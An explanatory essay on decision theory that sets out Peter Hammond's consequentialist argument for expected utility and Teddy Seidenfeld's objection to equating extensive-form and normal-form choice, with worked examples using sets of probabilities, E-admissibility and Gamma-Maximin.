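# Teddy Seidenfeld on Peter Hammond's consequentialist argument for expected utility

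## Decision trees, strategies and the axioms of expected utility

Expected utility theory is the standard account of rational choice under uncertainty. An agent must weight the value of each possible outcome by its probability and choose an option with the highest total. In 1988 the economist Peter Hammond, then at Stanford University, claimed to prove that anyone who makes staged decisions by consequences alone must follow this rule. Teddy Seidenfeld, a professor of philosophy and statistics at Carnegie Mellon University, rejects the proof. He accepts independence, the most disputed axiom of the theory, but denies that a rational agent's preferences must form a complete ordering. He defended this position in *Decision Theory Without "Independence" or Without "Ordering"* (1988), and Hammond replied in *Orderly Decision Theory* (1988). Hammond was still extending his approach in *Prerationality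 as Avoiding Predictably Regrettable Consequences* (2022).

### One decision in two forms

A decision tree is a diagram of a decision in stages. It has choice nodes, where the agent picks a branch, chance nodes, where events outside the agent's control determine the branch, and outcomes at the ends. Huntley and Troffaes (2011), in *Subtree Perfectness, Backward Induction, and Normal-Extensive Form Equivalence*, give the example of a walk in the Lake District. The walker first decides whether to buy a newspaper, which carries tomorrow's forecast and costs one unit of value, and then decides whether to take a waterproof. After that, it either rains or stays dry.

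The numbers in this example are invented. A dry walk is worth 20 without the waterproof and 15 with it, and a wet walk is worth 5 without it and 10 with it. The newspaper forecasts rain with probability 0.4. The probability of rain is 0.8 after a forecast of rain and 0.1 after a forecast of dry weather, so the overall probability of rain is 0.38.

In extensive form, the problem is a tree, and the walker makes each choice on reaching its node. The usual way to solve such a tree is backward induction, which begins with the last choices. After a forecast of rain, taking the waterproof has an expected value of 0.8 × 9 + 0.2 × 14 = 10, against 7 for leaving it at home. After a dry forecast, leaving it at home is worth 17.5 and taking it 13.5. Replacing these later choices with their best values gives buying the newspaper an expected value of 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 17.5 = 14.5. Without the newspaper,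 the best option is to leave the waterproof at home, which is worth 14.3. The walker should therefore buy the newspaper and follow the forecast.

In normal form, the same problem becomes a single choice, made at the start, among the walker's six strategies. A strategy is a complete plan that specifies what to do at every choice node the agent might reach.

| Strategy | Expected value |
|---|---|
| No newspaper, take the waterproof | 13.1 |
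| No newspaper, leave it at home | 14.3 |
| Newspaper, take it whatever the forecast | 12.1 |
| Newspaper, take it only if the forecast is rain | 14.5 |
| Newspaper, take it only if the forecast is dry | 10.9 |
| Newspaper, leave it at home whatever the forecast | 13.3 |

The list and the tree give the same answer, as they always do when strategies are compared by expected value. The value of a strategy is a weighted sum over the branches of the tree, so a better choice on one branch raises the total by the same amount whatever the other branches contain. On the traditional view, which R. Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa set out in their textbook *Games and Decisions* (1957), an analyst may always swap the tree for the list without changing what it is rational to do. Huntley and Troffaes confirm this equivalence for agents who maximise expected utility. They report that it fails for agents who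 do not, and credit Seidenfeld among others with having shown this.

They also point to a difference that appears when a rule permits more than one course of action. A solution in extensive form strikes out branches at each choice node and leaves the rest open, whereas a solution in normal form is a set of permitted strategies. Suppose a walker has bought the newspaper, and a rule permits "always take the waterproof" and "never take it" but neither of the plans that depend on the forecast. Striking out branches cannot produce this result, because the two permitted plans together use all four branches at the two choice nodes, and keeping all four also permits the two forbidden plans.

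### What expected utility requires

The formula, as Johanna Thoma (2018) gives it in *Instrumental Rationality Without Separability*, runs over the states of the world S₁ to Sₘ, exactly one of which is true:

EU(A) = p(S₁)·u(O₁) + p(S₂)·u(O₂) + … + p(Sₘ)·u(Oₘ)

Here O₁ is the outcome of option A in state S₁, p is the agent's probability and u is the agent's utility.

Utility in this sense is a measure that the theorist constructs from preferences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* illustrates this with a traveller choosing a holiday, who likes Cardiff best, then Bangkok, then Amsterdam. The theorist assigns utility 0 to Amsterdam and 1 to Cardiff. If the traveller is indifferent between Bangkok and a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam, the utility of Bangkok is 3/4. The choice of 0 and 1 is arbitrary, as with a temperature scale, but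 once it is made, the traveller's preferences determine the utility of Bangkok.

This procedure assumes that the traveller judges lotteries by their expected utility. In 1944, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern replaced this assumption with three axioms on preferences over lotteries. They showed that an agent whose preferences satisfy these axioms chooses as if maximising the expectation of some utility function.

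Ordering requires preferences to be complete and transitive. For every pair of cities, the traveller must prefer one or be indifferent between them, and if Cardiff is at least as good as Bangkok and Bangkok at least as good as Amsterdam, then Cardiff must be at least as good as Amsterdam. Independence requires anyone who prefers p to q also to prefer a mixture of p with r to the same mixture of q with r. For example, a traveller who prefers Cardiff to Bangkok must prefer a coin toss between Cardiff and staying at home to a coin toss between Bangkok and staying at home. Continuity requires that, when p is better than q and q is better than r, some lottery between p and r be better than q and another be worse. A traveller who prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam will give up Bangkok for a lottery between Cardiff and Amsterdam if the chance of Cardiff is high enough, and will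 refuse if it is too low.

The sure-thing principle, a close relative of independence, belongs to Leonard Savage's 1954 system, which derives the agent's probabilities as well as the utilities. Thoma illustrates the principle with a commuter who must choose between cycling and the train. If cycling is at least as good as the train when it rains, and at least as good when it doesn't, then it is at least as good for a commuter who does not know whether it will rain. Both principles rest on the idea that what happens in one event contributes to an option's value regardless of what would have happened in another.

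### The case against independence

The French economist Maurice Allais devised the best-known counterexample in 1953. It uses a lottery with a hundred tickets and two separate choices.

| | Tickets 1–89 | Tickets 90–99 | Ticket 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First choice, safe option | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| First choice, risky option | $1 million | $5 million | $0 |
| Second choice, safer option | $0 | $1 million | $1 million |
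| Second choice, riskier option | $0 | $5 million | $0 |

Many people take the certain million in the first choice. In the second, most prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. No utility function fits both preferences. Once the term for tickets 1–89 cancels, the first preference requires 0.11·u($1 million) to exceed 0.10·u($5 million) + 0.01·u($0), and the second requires the reverse.

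The usual pattern of choices directly violates independence. Within each choice, the two options give the same prize on tickets 1–89, and the prizes on the other eleven tickets are the same in the second choice as in the first. Only the shared prize on tickets 1–89 changes, from a million to nothing, and under independence that change should not affect which option a person prefers. Yet the pattern does not look foolish, because getting nothing on ticket 100 means something different to a person who could have had a million for certain.

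Following that last remark, one could try to save the axiom by counting disappointment or regret as part of the outcome. Winning nothing after turning down a certain million would then be worse than winning nothing in the second choice, and the two problems would no longer match. Thoma doubts that this removes the difficulty. Even if it explained most people's choices, one can imagine an agent who cares only about money and still has the Allais preferences. That agent would also be irrational under expected utility theory, and it is not obvious what the agent has done wrong.

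With the same preferences, an agent may choose differently as she moves through a decision tree than she would from a list of strategies at the start. In a version that Thoma adapts from the economist Mark Machina, the agent learns whether the winning ticket is among the first 89 before choosing, and has a choice to make only if it is not. She then faces the same choice in both problems, between a certain $1 million and a 10/11 chance of $5 million. If she prefers the certain million at that point, she will take it in the second problem, and so carry out the strategy that initially offered an 11% chance of $1 million, even though she would have picked the other strategy from the list.

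### The case against ordering

Doubts about ordering usually concern completeness. One example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy is whether an agent should be able to compare two more people learning to read with two more people reaching the age of sixty. Someone may think hard about both and still have no ranking. This need not mean that they consider the two equally good. If they did, any small improvement to one, such as a slightly better reading course, would make them prefer that one, but for many people it would not.

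How serious this is depends on what a preference is. For economists who identify preference with choice, completeness follows almost automatically, since a person who must choose will choose something. Most philosophers and decision theorists take preference to be a judgment that explains choice, and a person may lack such a judgment about some pairs of options. Many of them hold that rationality does not require completeness, though most would add, following the philosopher Richard Jeffrey, that it must be possible to complete a person's preferences without violating the other requirements.

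Transitivity has a firmer defence, the money pump. Suppose a traveller finds Bangkok at least as good as Amsterdam and Cardiff at least as good as Bangkok, but strictly prefers Amsterdam to Cardiff. Starting with a ticket to Amsterdam, the traveller will swap it for Bangkok, swap Bangkok for Cardiff, and then pay to get Amsterdam back, ending up with the original ticket minus the fee. The money pump requires a cycle of preferences, and a person who cannot rank two options does not necessarily have one.

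### Sets of probabilities

Gaps in preference can come from belief as well as from values. Suppose one expert puts the probability of an event at 0.25 and another puts it at 0.75, and an agent has no grounds for trusting either expert more or for settling on a figure in between. A set of probability functions represents the agent's beliefs. The agent prefers one option to another when its expected utility is higher under every function in the set, and may have no preference when the functions disagree. In *A Representation of Partially Ordered Preferences*, Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane (1995) gave axioms for preferences with such gaps and proved that a set of expected utilities represents any preferences that satisfy them.

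Comparing expected utilities one function at a time does not settle what the agent should choose, and theorists have proposed several rules. Gamma-Maximin selects the option whose lowest expected utility over the set is highest. E-admissibility, which the philosopher Isaac Levi introduced, permits an option if it maximises expected utility, among the available options, for at least one probability in the set. Seidenfeld favours E-admissibility, and his example with three options shows how much the rules can differ. Option A yields 1 unit of utility if event E occurs and 0 otherwise, B yields the reverse, and C yields 0.4 for certain. The probability of E lies anywhere between 0.25 and 0.75.

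| Option | If E occurs | If E does not occur | Lowest expected utility | Highest expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| C | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

Gamma-Maximin picks only C, because 0.4 is the highest of the three minimum values. E-admissibility rules out C and permits both A and B, without choosing between them. If the probability of E is p, A has expected utility p and B has expected utility 1 − p, so A is best when p is at least 0.5 and B is best when p is at most 0.5. The larger of the two is never below 0.5, so C, with an expected utility of 0.4, is never best.

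Gamma-Maximin satisfies ordering, because it assigns each option a single number, but it violates independence. It ranks C above A, since their minimum expected utilities are 0.4 and 0.25. The ranking reverses when each is mixed with B by the toss of a fair coin. The mixture of A and B has an expected utility of 0.5 whatever the probability of E, because the two bets hedge each other. The mixture of C and B has an expected utility of 0.2 + 0.5 × (1 − p), which falls to 0.325 when p is 0.75. Gamma-Maximin therefore ranks the mixture with A above the mixture with C, although both options were mixed with B in the same proportion.

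E-admissibility, by contrast, satisfies independence but violates ordering. Independence holds because, under any given probability, mixing every available option with B halves each option's expected payoff and then adds the same amount to all of them, so whichever option was best is still best. The three options show that ordering fails. Offered only A and C, the agent may choose either, since C is better when p is below 0.4. The same is true of B and C, where C is better when p is above 0.6, and of A and B. If these were ties in a complete ordering, all three options would be equally good and the agent could choose any of them from the full menu, but C is not permitted there. If A and C were tied, raising both of A's payments by 0.01 would also rule out C. Yet the agent may still choose C over the new option, even though the new option is better than the old A under every probability.

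## Hammond's case: choosing by consequences implies expected utility

E-admissibility violates ordering, and Gamma-Maximin violates independence. Hammond's 1988 theorem rules out both, along with every other rule that violates either axiom, without assuming ordering or independence. In *Consequentialist Decision Theory and Utilitarian Ethics* (1992), Hammond explains that because critics had attacked the standard axioms, he would derive them from requirements that seem easier to accept, on behaviour in decision trees.

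### The premises

The theorem is about behaviour rules. A behaviour rule specifies which branches the agent may take at each choice node of each tree, and it may allow more than one branch at a node. The feasible set of a tree contains every lottery over outcomes that some strategy would produce. The choice set contains the lotteries the agent can reach by taking only allowed branches. Hammond computes both sets by working backwards from the ends of the tree. At a choice node, he pools the lotteries from all the branches to get the feasible set, and from only the allowed branches to get the choice set. At a chance node, he takes one lottery from each branch and mixes them in proportion to the branches' probabilities.

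Hammond's first requirement, unrestricted domain, is that the rule cover every finite decision tree whose outcomes come from a given set, and always allow at least one branch. A theory that covered only some trees would give no guidance if one of the others arose. An agent also cannot avoid choosing, since doing nothing, where possible, is itself a branch.

Subtree consistency requires an agent to behave the same way at a node whether the part of the tree that starts there is the whole problem or belongs to a larger one. By the time the agent reaches the node, the other branches are closed. Hammond calls the requirement almost tautological. It applies to behaviour and not to plans, so even a naive agent can satisfy it. In *Rationality in Economics*, Hammond gives the example of a teenager who would most like to smoke for a few years and then stop, and would rather never start than smoke for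 life. Once addicted, the teenager will prefer to continue. A naive teenager ignores this, starts smoking with the intention of stopping, and never stops. The plan fails, but the teenager's behaviour at the later node is the same in the full tree as in the part that remains.

Consequentialism does exclude the naive teenager, because it requires any two trees with the same feasible set to have the same choice set. Offered the three outcomes in a single choice, the teenager would choose to smoke for a few years, but in the tree the teenager ends up smoking for life. If consequentialism holds, a single function c picks the acceptable lotteries from any menu, and the choice set of every tree equals c applied to its feasible set.

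The premise draws on Savage, who had defined an act as an assignment of outcomes to states of the world, so two acts with the same outcome in every state are the same act. Hammond also lets outcomes include anything that matters to the decision, such as respect for rights or a resolution kept or broken. He admits that this makes consequentialism a tautology until someone specifies which outcomes count, and he would rather argue about which ones should. But defining outcomes this broadly causes a problem with unrestricted domain, which allows any outcome to appear in any tree. If "nothing, after turning down a certain million" is an outcome, it must appear in some trees where the agent never had the chance of a certain million. Hammond accepts purely hypothetical problems, but it is hard to say what a choice in such a tree would be.

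### Deriving an ordering

Suppose a menu M of outcomes contains a smaller menu S. In one tree, the agent can either take an outcome outside S immediately or move to a later node and choose from S there. The agent can reach every outcome in M, so the feasible set is M.

At the later node, the remaining tree has the feasible set S. By consequentialism, the acceptable choices in that tree on its own are c(S), and by subtree consistency they are the same when it is part of the larger tree. If the agent may move to the later node, the outcomes in S that she may end up with are therefore exactly those in c(S). If she may not move there, she can end up with none of them. But consequentialism also applies to the tree as a whole, whose choice set must be c(M). It follows that:

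if c(M) contains anything from S, then c(S) = c(M) ∩ S

In words, the acceptable choices from the smaller menu are whichever acceptable choices from the larger menu it contains, if it contains any.

The derivation depends on equating the choice set of the two-stage tree with c(M). In the tree, the agent first decides whether to move on and only later chooses from S. In the one-shot problem, she chooses from all of M at once, which amounts to choosing a whole strategy at the start. Seidenfeld denies that the two problems are equivalent.

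The condition implies an ordering. Hammond notes in *Consequentialism and Bayesian Rationality in Normal Form Games* that this can be proved directly or by using a 1959 result by the economist Kenneth Arrow. In this ordering, x ranks at least as high as y if the agent may choose x from the pair {x, y}. The ranking is complete because the behaviour rule allows at least one choice from every pair.

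To show transitivity, suppose that x ranks at least as high as y, and y at least as high as z. At least one of the three must be acceptable when all are available. If z is acceptable, the condition applied to {y, z} makes y acceptable too, since y is acceptable from that pair. If y is acceptable, the condition applied to {x, y} makes x acceptable in the same way. So x is acceptable from the full menu and, by the condition, from {x, z}. Similar reasoning shows that the acceptable choices from any finite menu are exactly the options that rank at least as high as all the others.

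Hammond gives an example of how a planner without an ordering can go wrong. Two people rank four policies, one in the order b, d, a, c and the other in the order a, c, b, d. Both prefer a to c and b to d, and they disagree about every other pair. A planner who rejects a policy only if another is better for both people will accept a or b from the full list. Suppose instead that the planner must first choose between the pair {a, d} and the pair {b, c}. Once only a and d remain, the planner may pick d, because a is not better for both people, even though d was unacceptable at the start. The planner could avoid this by remembering that b was once available. Hammond objects that some still earlier option might then have ruled out a or b, so the tree would no longer describe the whole problem.

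E-admissibility violates the condition in the same way. When both bets and the sure 0.4 are available, the agent is not permitted to choose the 0.4, but she is permitted to choose it once the bet against E is removed.

### Deriving independence

Hammond published the result about ordering in 1977. In 1980 he realised that adding chance nodes would also yield independence, as he told the economist and philosopher Philippe Mongin in *Interview of Peter J. Hammond* (2019).

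Suppose a chance node leads to a choice between lotteries p and q with probability α, and otherwise gives r. The agent has two strategies, which produce the mixtures αp + (1 − α)r and αq + (1 − α)r. If she reaches the choice node, only p and q remain, so she may choose anything in c({p, q}). The choice set of the full tree therefore contains the mixture with p exactly when p is in c({p, q}), and likewise for q.

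Now suppose the agent chooses between the two mixtures in a single choice. The feasible set is the same, so by consequentialism the choice set must be the same too. Hence the mixture with p ranks at least as high as the mixture with q if and only if p ranks at least as high as q, which is independence.

The crucial step here is to equate the choice behind the chance node with the one-shot choice between mixtures. In the tree, the agent chooses between p and q only after chance has ruled out r, whereas in the one-shot problem she chooses a whole strategy while r is still possible. An agent with the Allais preferences takes the certain million inside the tree, although she would have picked the other strategy in the one-shot problem.

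The derivation requires α to be positive. If α were zero, both strategies would give r for certain. Hammond holds that an agent may follow a strategy if and only if its consequences are acceptable, so she could follow either one. By subtree consistency, she could then choose either p or q when facing that pair, and every lottery would rank equal to every other. In *Consequentialism, Non-Archimedean Probabilities, and Lexicographic Expected Utility*, Hammond considers it excusable to exclude zero probabilities when there is a single agent. Excluding them causes trouble in games, where players must consider how others would respond to moves that nobody is expected to make, so he introduces infinitesimal probabilities for games.

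The converse also holds. If an agent has any preference ordering that satisfies independence, and may take any branch that keeps a best feasible lottery available, its behaviour satisfies unrestricted domain, subtree consistency and consequentialism. Because these three premises together imply ordering and independence, anyone who gives up either must also give up at least one of the premises.

### Continuity, utility and probability

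Ordering and independence alone do not imply expected utility. An agent can satisfy both axioms while caring first about the probability of outcome y₁ and considering the probability of y₂ only to break ties. Suppose one lottery gives y₁ or y₂ with equal probability, and another gives y₁ with probability 0.5 + 1/m and y₃ otherwise. She chooses the second lottery however large m is. In the limit, when both lotteries give y₁ with probability 0.5, she chooses the first. No utility function fits these choices, because once m is large enough, the extra 1/m chance of y₁ cannot make up for getting y₃ instead of y₂.

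Hammond excludes such preferences with his continuity premise, which applies to a sequence of trees that differ only in the probabilities at their chance nodes, where those probabilities converge to positive limits. If the agent may take a certain branch in every tree after some point in the sequence, she may also take it in the tree with the limiting probabilities.

Continuity extends the calibration of Bangkok against Cardiff and Amsterdam to every outcome y. Some lottery between the best and the worst outcome is as good as y, and the utility v(y) is the chance of the best outcome in that lottery. By independence, replacing every outcome in a lottery with its equivalent lottery leaves the original lottery's rank unchanged. The result is a lottery between the best and worst outcomes, and its chance of the best outcome is p(y₁)·v(y₁) + … + p(yₖ)·v(yₖ), the expected utility of the original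 lottery.

So far the tree has supplied all the probabilities. Hammond also allows event nodes, where the agent learns which of several events has occurred but has no probabilities to go on. Putting the choice between p and q behind an event node, and comparing the tree with a one-shot choice as before, yields a form of the sure-thing principle. If the agent also ranks at least three outcomes differently in each state, and continuity holds, then the value of an option is a sum over states and outcomes:

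V = Σₛ Σᵧ λₛ(y)·v(s, y)

Here λₛ(y) is the option's probability of giving outcome y in state s. The numbers v(s, y) do not separate belief from value. A high v(s, y) for winning money when it rains could mean that the person choosing thinks rain is likely, or that they value money more when it rains.

To separate probability from utility, Hammond assumes state independence: the agent ranks lotteries over outcomes the same way in every state. He also adopts Francis Anscombe and Robert Aumann's assumption that it makes no difference whether a lottery takes place before or after the agent learns the state. Then v(s, y) has the form aₛ + ρₛ·u(y), with one utility function u for all states and a positive weight ρₛ for each. The probability of a state is its share of the total weight. For example, if rain, cloud and sun have weights 2, 1 and 1, the probability of rain is 1/2. If the agent learns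 that it will not be sunny, the weights 2 and 1 remain, and the probability of rain rises to 2/3. This agrees with Bayes' rule because the same weights govern choices before and after the news. Every event has a probability above zero, and has only one, so the result rules out a set of probabilities.

### Hammond's later restatements

In the interview with Mongin, Hammond said that consequentialism "does by far the most work" of the premises. He described it as an application of von Neumann's 1928 claim that reducing a game from extensive form to normal form loses nothing. Hammond believes that this claim fails for most games but holds for a single decision-maker. Seidenfeld agrees that the argument depends mainly on this step, but he and Hammond disagree about whether it is sound.

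Hammond also replied to Mark Machina and Edward McClennen, who defend agents that violate independence. On his reading, both treat the remaining part of a tree as different from a complete tree, so that past risks or resolutions can still count. He argued that if this is legitimate, it should be equally legitimate in trees without chance nodes. His derivation of ordering would then fail as well, although both critics take ordering for granted. This part of the reply does not apply to Seidenfeld, who does not take ordering for granted. Hammond also worried, more generally, that one would have to ask what had preceded any tree before analysing it.

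In 2022 Hammond recast the theorem in terms of "prerationality". An agent's pairwise preferences are prerational if some behaviour rule for all finite trees agrees with them and avoids predictably regrettable consequences. Regret here covers mistakes the agent could have recognised in advance, not bad luck. In an example Hammond borrows from Savage, a man buying a car for $2,134.56 is tempted to add a radio for another $93.85, but realises that he would never pay so much for a radio if he already owned the car. Hammond proves that preferences are prerational if and only if they are complete and transitive and satisfy independence and the sure-thing principle.

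Hammond's premises have changed less than his vocabulary. The regrettable options are those that c leaves out, and the definition still requires the choice set at every node to equal c applied to the feasible set. Hammond assumes completeness from the start by stipulating that every menu contains at least one option that is not regrettable. Subtree consistency is no longer a separate premise, since he counts only what the agent does at each node and ignores earlier plans. In *Bounded Rationality with Subjective Evaluations in Enlivened but Truncated Decision Trees*, Hammond (2025) keeps this approach but calls past work of this kind seriously limited in its relevance, because real agents, like chess players, cannot model the whole tree. He had written earlier, in the paper on normal form games, that his arguments "do not really justify Bayesian rationality" and only show that critics must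 explain how to choose in trees.

In *Consequentialist Foundations for Expected Utility*, posted in August, Grilo (2026) shared a plain-language summary of the 1988 theorems written by the language model Claude Opus 5. Hammond called it "a very good summary of the most important parts". Grilo had the model revise it after a reader, Anthony DiGiovanni, found the premises unclear, so Hammond may have approved an earlier wording.

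DiGiovanni also objected that the theorem shows only that a complete ranking can represent an agent's behaviour, not that the agent should have complete preferences when deliberating. Grilo, who had only skimmed Hammond's article, agreed and quoted Claude's answer that an agent who finds two options incomparable and picks one arbitrarily behaves exactly like an agent who finds them equally good. This is true of a single pair of options but not across several pairs. A small improvement to one option breaks a tie, but it may not settle a choice between incomparable options. Hammond's premises require the improvement to settle the choice in both cases, so they restrict what an agent with incomplete preferences may do, however she deliberates.

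## Seidenfeld's objection: a strategy is not an option the agent can now choose

Hammond derives both ordering and independence by equating a decision tree with a single choice among everything it could lead to. Seidenfeld criticized this step in *When Normal and Extensive Form Decisions Differ* (1994), which he had presented in August 1991 at a congress on logic and the philosophy of science in Uppsala. In the abstract he objects to the "traditional" view in Luce and Raiffa's textbook, which reduces sequential decisions to non-sequential ones. He notes that this reduction already has critics, both inside and outside expected utility theory, and sets out to join them. According to Encyclopedia.com's *Decision Theory*, the traditional view "now has few adherents".

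Thoma treats the 1988 and 1994 papers as a reply to Hammond. On her account, Seidenfeld does not dispute that an agent who violates independence will, in some trees, end up with a lottery she would have rejected at the start. He denies that this makes the agent irrational, because the better strategy was never available to her. She could describe it at the outset, but it included a later choice that she knew she would not make.

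### What the agent can choose at the first node

Isaac Levi criticised Hammond along similar lines. Levi's *Consequentialism and sequential choice* (1991) opens with a two-stage tree. The agent first goes left or right. Going left leads for certain to a choice between outcomes 1 and 2, and going right to a choice between 3 and 4. In normal form, this is a choice among four outcomes, but at the first stage the agent can only go left or right. The consequence of going left is that she will face another choice, and the value of that consequence to her depends on what she expects to do then. Someone can value acts entirely by their consequences, as Savage did, and still deny that the agent has four options at the first stage.

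Hammond's own example of the teenage smoker illustrates the same point within expected utility theory, since the teenager may maximise expected utility at every moment, with tastes that change after addiction. The naive teenager mistakenly treats "smoke for a few years and then stop" as an option, when the only options at the outset are to start or not to start. A sophisticated teenager predicts the later choice, takes it as given, and never starts. This teenager also violates Hammond's consequentialism, because the teenager would not pick never starting from the list.

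Expected utility maximisers can have trouble following their plans even if their tastes never change. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz discusses a variant of Newcomb's problem in which a box contains money only if a predictor has forecast that the agent will make a certain choice. He finds that an attractive form of causal decision theory, which judges acts by what they would bring about, can permit an agent to choose a plan but forbid at least one of its steps. Huntley and Troffaes exclude such cases from their theorems by assuming that the agent's decisions and the state of the world are independent.

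### Hammond's premises one by one

According to the *Editors' Note* to the 1988 exchange, Seidenfeld would give up ordering, McClennen would give up independence, and Hammond would give up neither. To give up ordering, Seidenfeld must reject at least one of Hammond's premises.

He does not need to reject unrestricted domain. For any probability in the agent's set, some available option has the highest expected utility, so E-admissibility always permits at least one branch once the agent has predicted her later choices.

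Seidenfeld's objection depends on subtree consistency. The agent cannot now choose the better strategy because, at the later node, she will choose as if the part of the tree that remains were the whole problem. If an earlier plan could change her choice there, the strategy would be available.

Seidenfeld denies the premise of consequentialism, but only in part. In *Consequentialist constructions*, McClennen (1990) finds two requirements in it. The first is that, in a single choice among plans, a plan is acceptable if its consequences are acceptable among all the feasible consequences. E-admissibility meets this requirement, since it compares plans only by the expected utility of their outcomes. The second is that, in Hammond's words, "the structure of the decision tree must be irrelevant" to the outcomes of the agent's choices. This is the equivalence of normal and extensive form, which Seidenfeld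 rejects in the 1988 and 1994 papers.

Continuity matters little here, because giving it up would not allow a set of probabilities. Seidenfeld has studied preferences that violate continuity, and his Carnegie Mellon University page lists a 2018 presentation called *Three grades of coherence for non-Archimedean preferences*.

The same page lists *State-dependent Utilities* (1990), which bears on the last part of Hammond's theorem, where he separates probability from utility. Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane argued there that the probabilities are unique only once we choose which outcomes have the same value in every state. Suppose a dollar is worth 100 yen in one state and 200 yen in another, and an agent is indifferent between winning a dollar in the first state and a dollar in the second. If dollars have constant value, the two states are equally probable. But the agent is also indifferent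 between 100 yen in the first state and 200 yen in the second, so if yen have constant value, the first state is twice as probable. This problem would remain even if Hammond's derivations of ordering and independence were sound.

### Where the derivation of ordering breaks

Seidenfeld's three options show what happens without the equivalence. Bet A pays 1 if event E occurs, bet B pays 1 if it does not, and C pays 0.4 for certain. The probability p of E lies anywhere between 0.25 and 0.75. The calculation uses Seidenfeld's numbers, but the following tree is not his. The agent can take B immediately or move on to a node where she chooses between A and C.

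At the later node, E-admissibility permits both A and C. At the first node, it permits both taking B and moving on, whatever the agent expects to do later. If p is 0.75, B is worth 0.25 and moving on is worth at least 0.4. If p is 0.25, B is worth 0.75 and moving on is worth at most 0.4. So she may end up with any of the three options. But if she chooses among strategies at the start, E-admissibility rules out "move on and take C", just as it rules out C when A, B and C are all available.

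In Hammond's notation, the full menu M = {A, B, C} has acceptable choices c(M) = {A, B}, and the smaller menu S = {A, C} has acceptable choices c(S) = {A, C}. Subtree consistency requires the agent to treat both A and C as acceptable at the later node, and Seidenfeld agrees. The contradiction arises only if the choice set of the whole tree, {A, B, C}, must also equal c(M). Without that requirement, the tree does not link c(S) to c(M), so Hammond cannot derive the condition that implies an ordering.

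One possible reason to think that the agent should not end up with C is that no single probability supports both of her choices, since C is better than A only when p is below 0.4 and better than B only when p is above 0.6. But neither A nor B is better than C under every probability. She has not accepted a sure loss either, since C pays more than A if E does not occur and more than B if it does. She could do better with a plan to toss a fair coin and take A on heads and B on tails, which is worth 0.5 whatever the probability of E. But that plan also requires her to choose A over C later, and she cannot make that choice in advance.

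The agent does satisfy a weaker form of the equivalence, proposed by the philosopher Dmitri Gallow. Suppose someone may choose an option other than X from a menu. If they must instead either take X or go on to choose among the other options, Gallow's principle allows them to decline X, as long as they are certain to keep the same desires, stay rational and learn nothing unexpected. Here the agent may choose A from the full menu, and she may decline B. The principle does not restrict what she chooses next, so it does not rule out C.

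### Declining free information

An example in Seidenfeld's *A contrast between two decision rules* (2002) shows that the two forms also lead to different choices under Gamma-Maximin. Bet D, worth 0.5 whatever the value of p, becomes bet A if a fair coin lands heads and bet B if it lands tails. The agent can buy D now for 0.40, or she can see how the coin lands and then either buy D for 0.35 or take 0.05 for certain.

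| Strategy | Lowest expected utility |
|---|---|
| Buy D before the toss | 0.10 |
| Wait, and buy D however the coin lands | 0.15 |
| Wait, and buy D only after heads | −0.025 |
| Wait, and buy D only after tails | −0.025 |
| Wait, and take 0.05 however the coin lands | 0.05 |

Under Gamma-Maximin, the best plan on this list is to wait and then buy D. But once the coin lands heads, D is bet A, whose lowest expected utility is 0.25, so buying it for 0.35 is worth −0.10. After tails, D is bet B and the calculation is the same, so the agent takes the 0.05 in both cases. If she foresees this, she compares 0.10 for buying now with 0.05 for waiting, and buys now, even though waiting would let her see the coin for free and buy D at a lower price.

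By buying now, the agent ends up 0.05 worse off than if she had waited and bought D, whatever happens to the coin and to E. But if a strategy is not an option she can now choose, this does not show that she chose badly at the first node, because if she had waited, she would have taken the 0.05 instead of buying D.

E-admissibility permits her to buy D after heads, because A at that price is better than 0.05 when p is above 0.4, and after tails, because B at that price is better than 0.05 when p is below 0.6. But it also permits her to take the 0.05 after either result. If she expects to do that, she too will buy D before the toss for the higher price. So what she should do now depends on how she predicts she will make later choices that her preferences do not settle.

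### Which rules make the two forms agree

Huntley and Troffaes (2012), in *Identifying subtree perfectness in decision trees*, study a property that would prevent these conflicts. A rule is subtree perfect if the strategies it selects for a whole tree, restricted to any later part they reach, are exactly the strategies it would select for that part alone. Huntley and Troffaes compare this property to Hammond's consistency and consequentialism combined.

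In their earlier paper, Huntley and Troffaes proved that a subtree perfect rule gives equivalent solutions in normal and extensive form. The conditions for subtree perfection include the condition on larger and smaller menus that implies an ordering. They are very similar to the conditions Hammond found, although he started from the extensive form and considered a narrower class of rules. Seidenfeld can accept this mathematics, since he and Hammond disagree about whether a rational agent's choices must meet these conditions.

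Neither E-admissibility nor Gamma-Maximin is subtree perfect, but E-admissibility always permits the agent to carry out a strategy that it permitted at the start, although it may also permit her to do other things. This is because if a strategy has the highest expected utility under some probability, then at any later node that it has a positive chance of reaching, the rest of the strategy is still best under that probability, updated on what the agent has learned. Otherwise, replacing the rest with something better would have improved the whole strategy. Gamma-Maximin may forbid the agent to carry out the strategy it selected, as with buying D after the toss. Huntley and Troffaes find that two of the rules they examine satisfy a weaker form of subtree perfectness, because both meet the conditions of their theorem on backward induction.

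### Keeping to a plan

McClennen agrees with Seidenfeld that Hammond's argument fails, but thinks the better strategy is available. In what he calls resolute choice, an agent picks the best strategy at the start and carries it out, even at nodes where she would choose differently if the rest of the tree were the whole problem. She therefore violates subtree consistency, but her choices in the tree match those she would make from the list. A resolute follower of Gamma-Maximin would wait for the coin and buy D for 0.35.

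To do this, she must pay 0.35 for a bet whose lowest expected utility is by then 0.25, although she could take 0.05 instead. Resolution requires much less of an agent who follows E-admissibility. If she passed up B intending to take A, she only has to remember her plan, because she can take A at the later node without acting against any preference.

Thoma argues that Seidenfeld and McClennen disagree because they rely on different views of what an agent's ends are. If the agent's ends at each moment include getting the lottery she prefers among those still open, she should follow that preference at every node. This supports Seidenfeld, since she is then not at fault when the result differs from what she would have picked at the start.

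McClennen's position makes more sense if the agent's ends concern only final outcomes. Thoma imagines the Cookie Monster, who cares only about how many cookies he gets, deciding whether to give up 40 cookies for a coin toss that could win him 100. Either choice seems rational, because it isn't clear which one serves his desire for cookies better. If so, an agent who happens to prefer the safer lottery at a later node can still rationally take the riskier one she had planned on.

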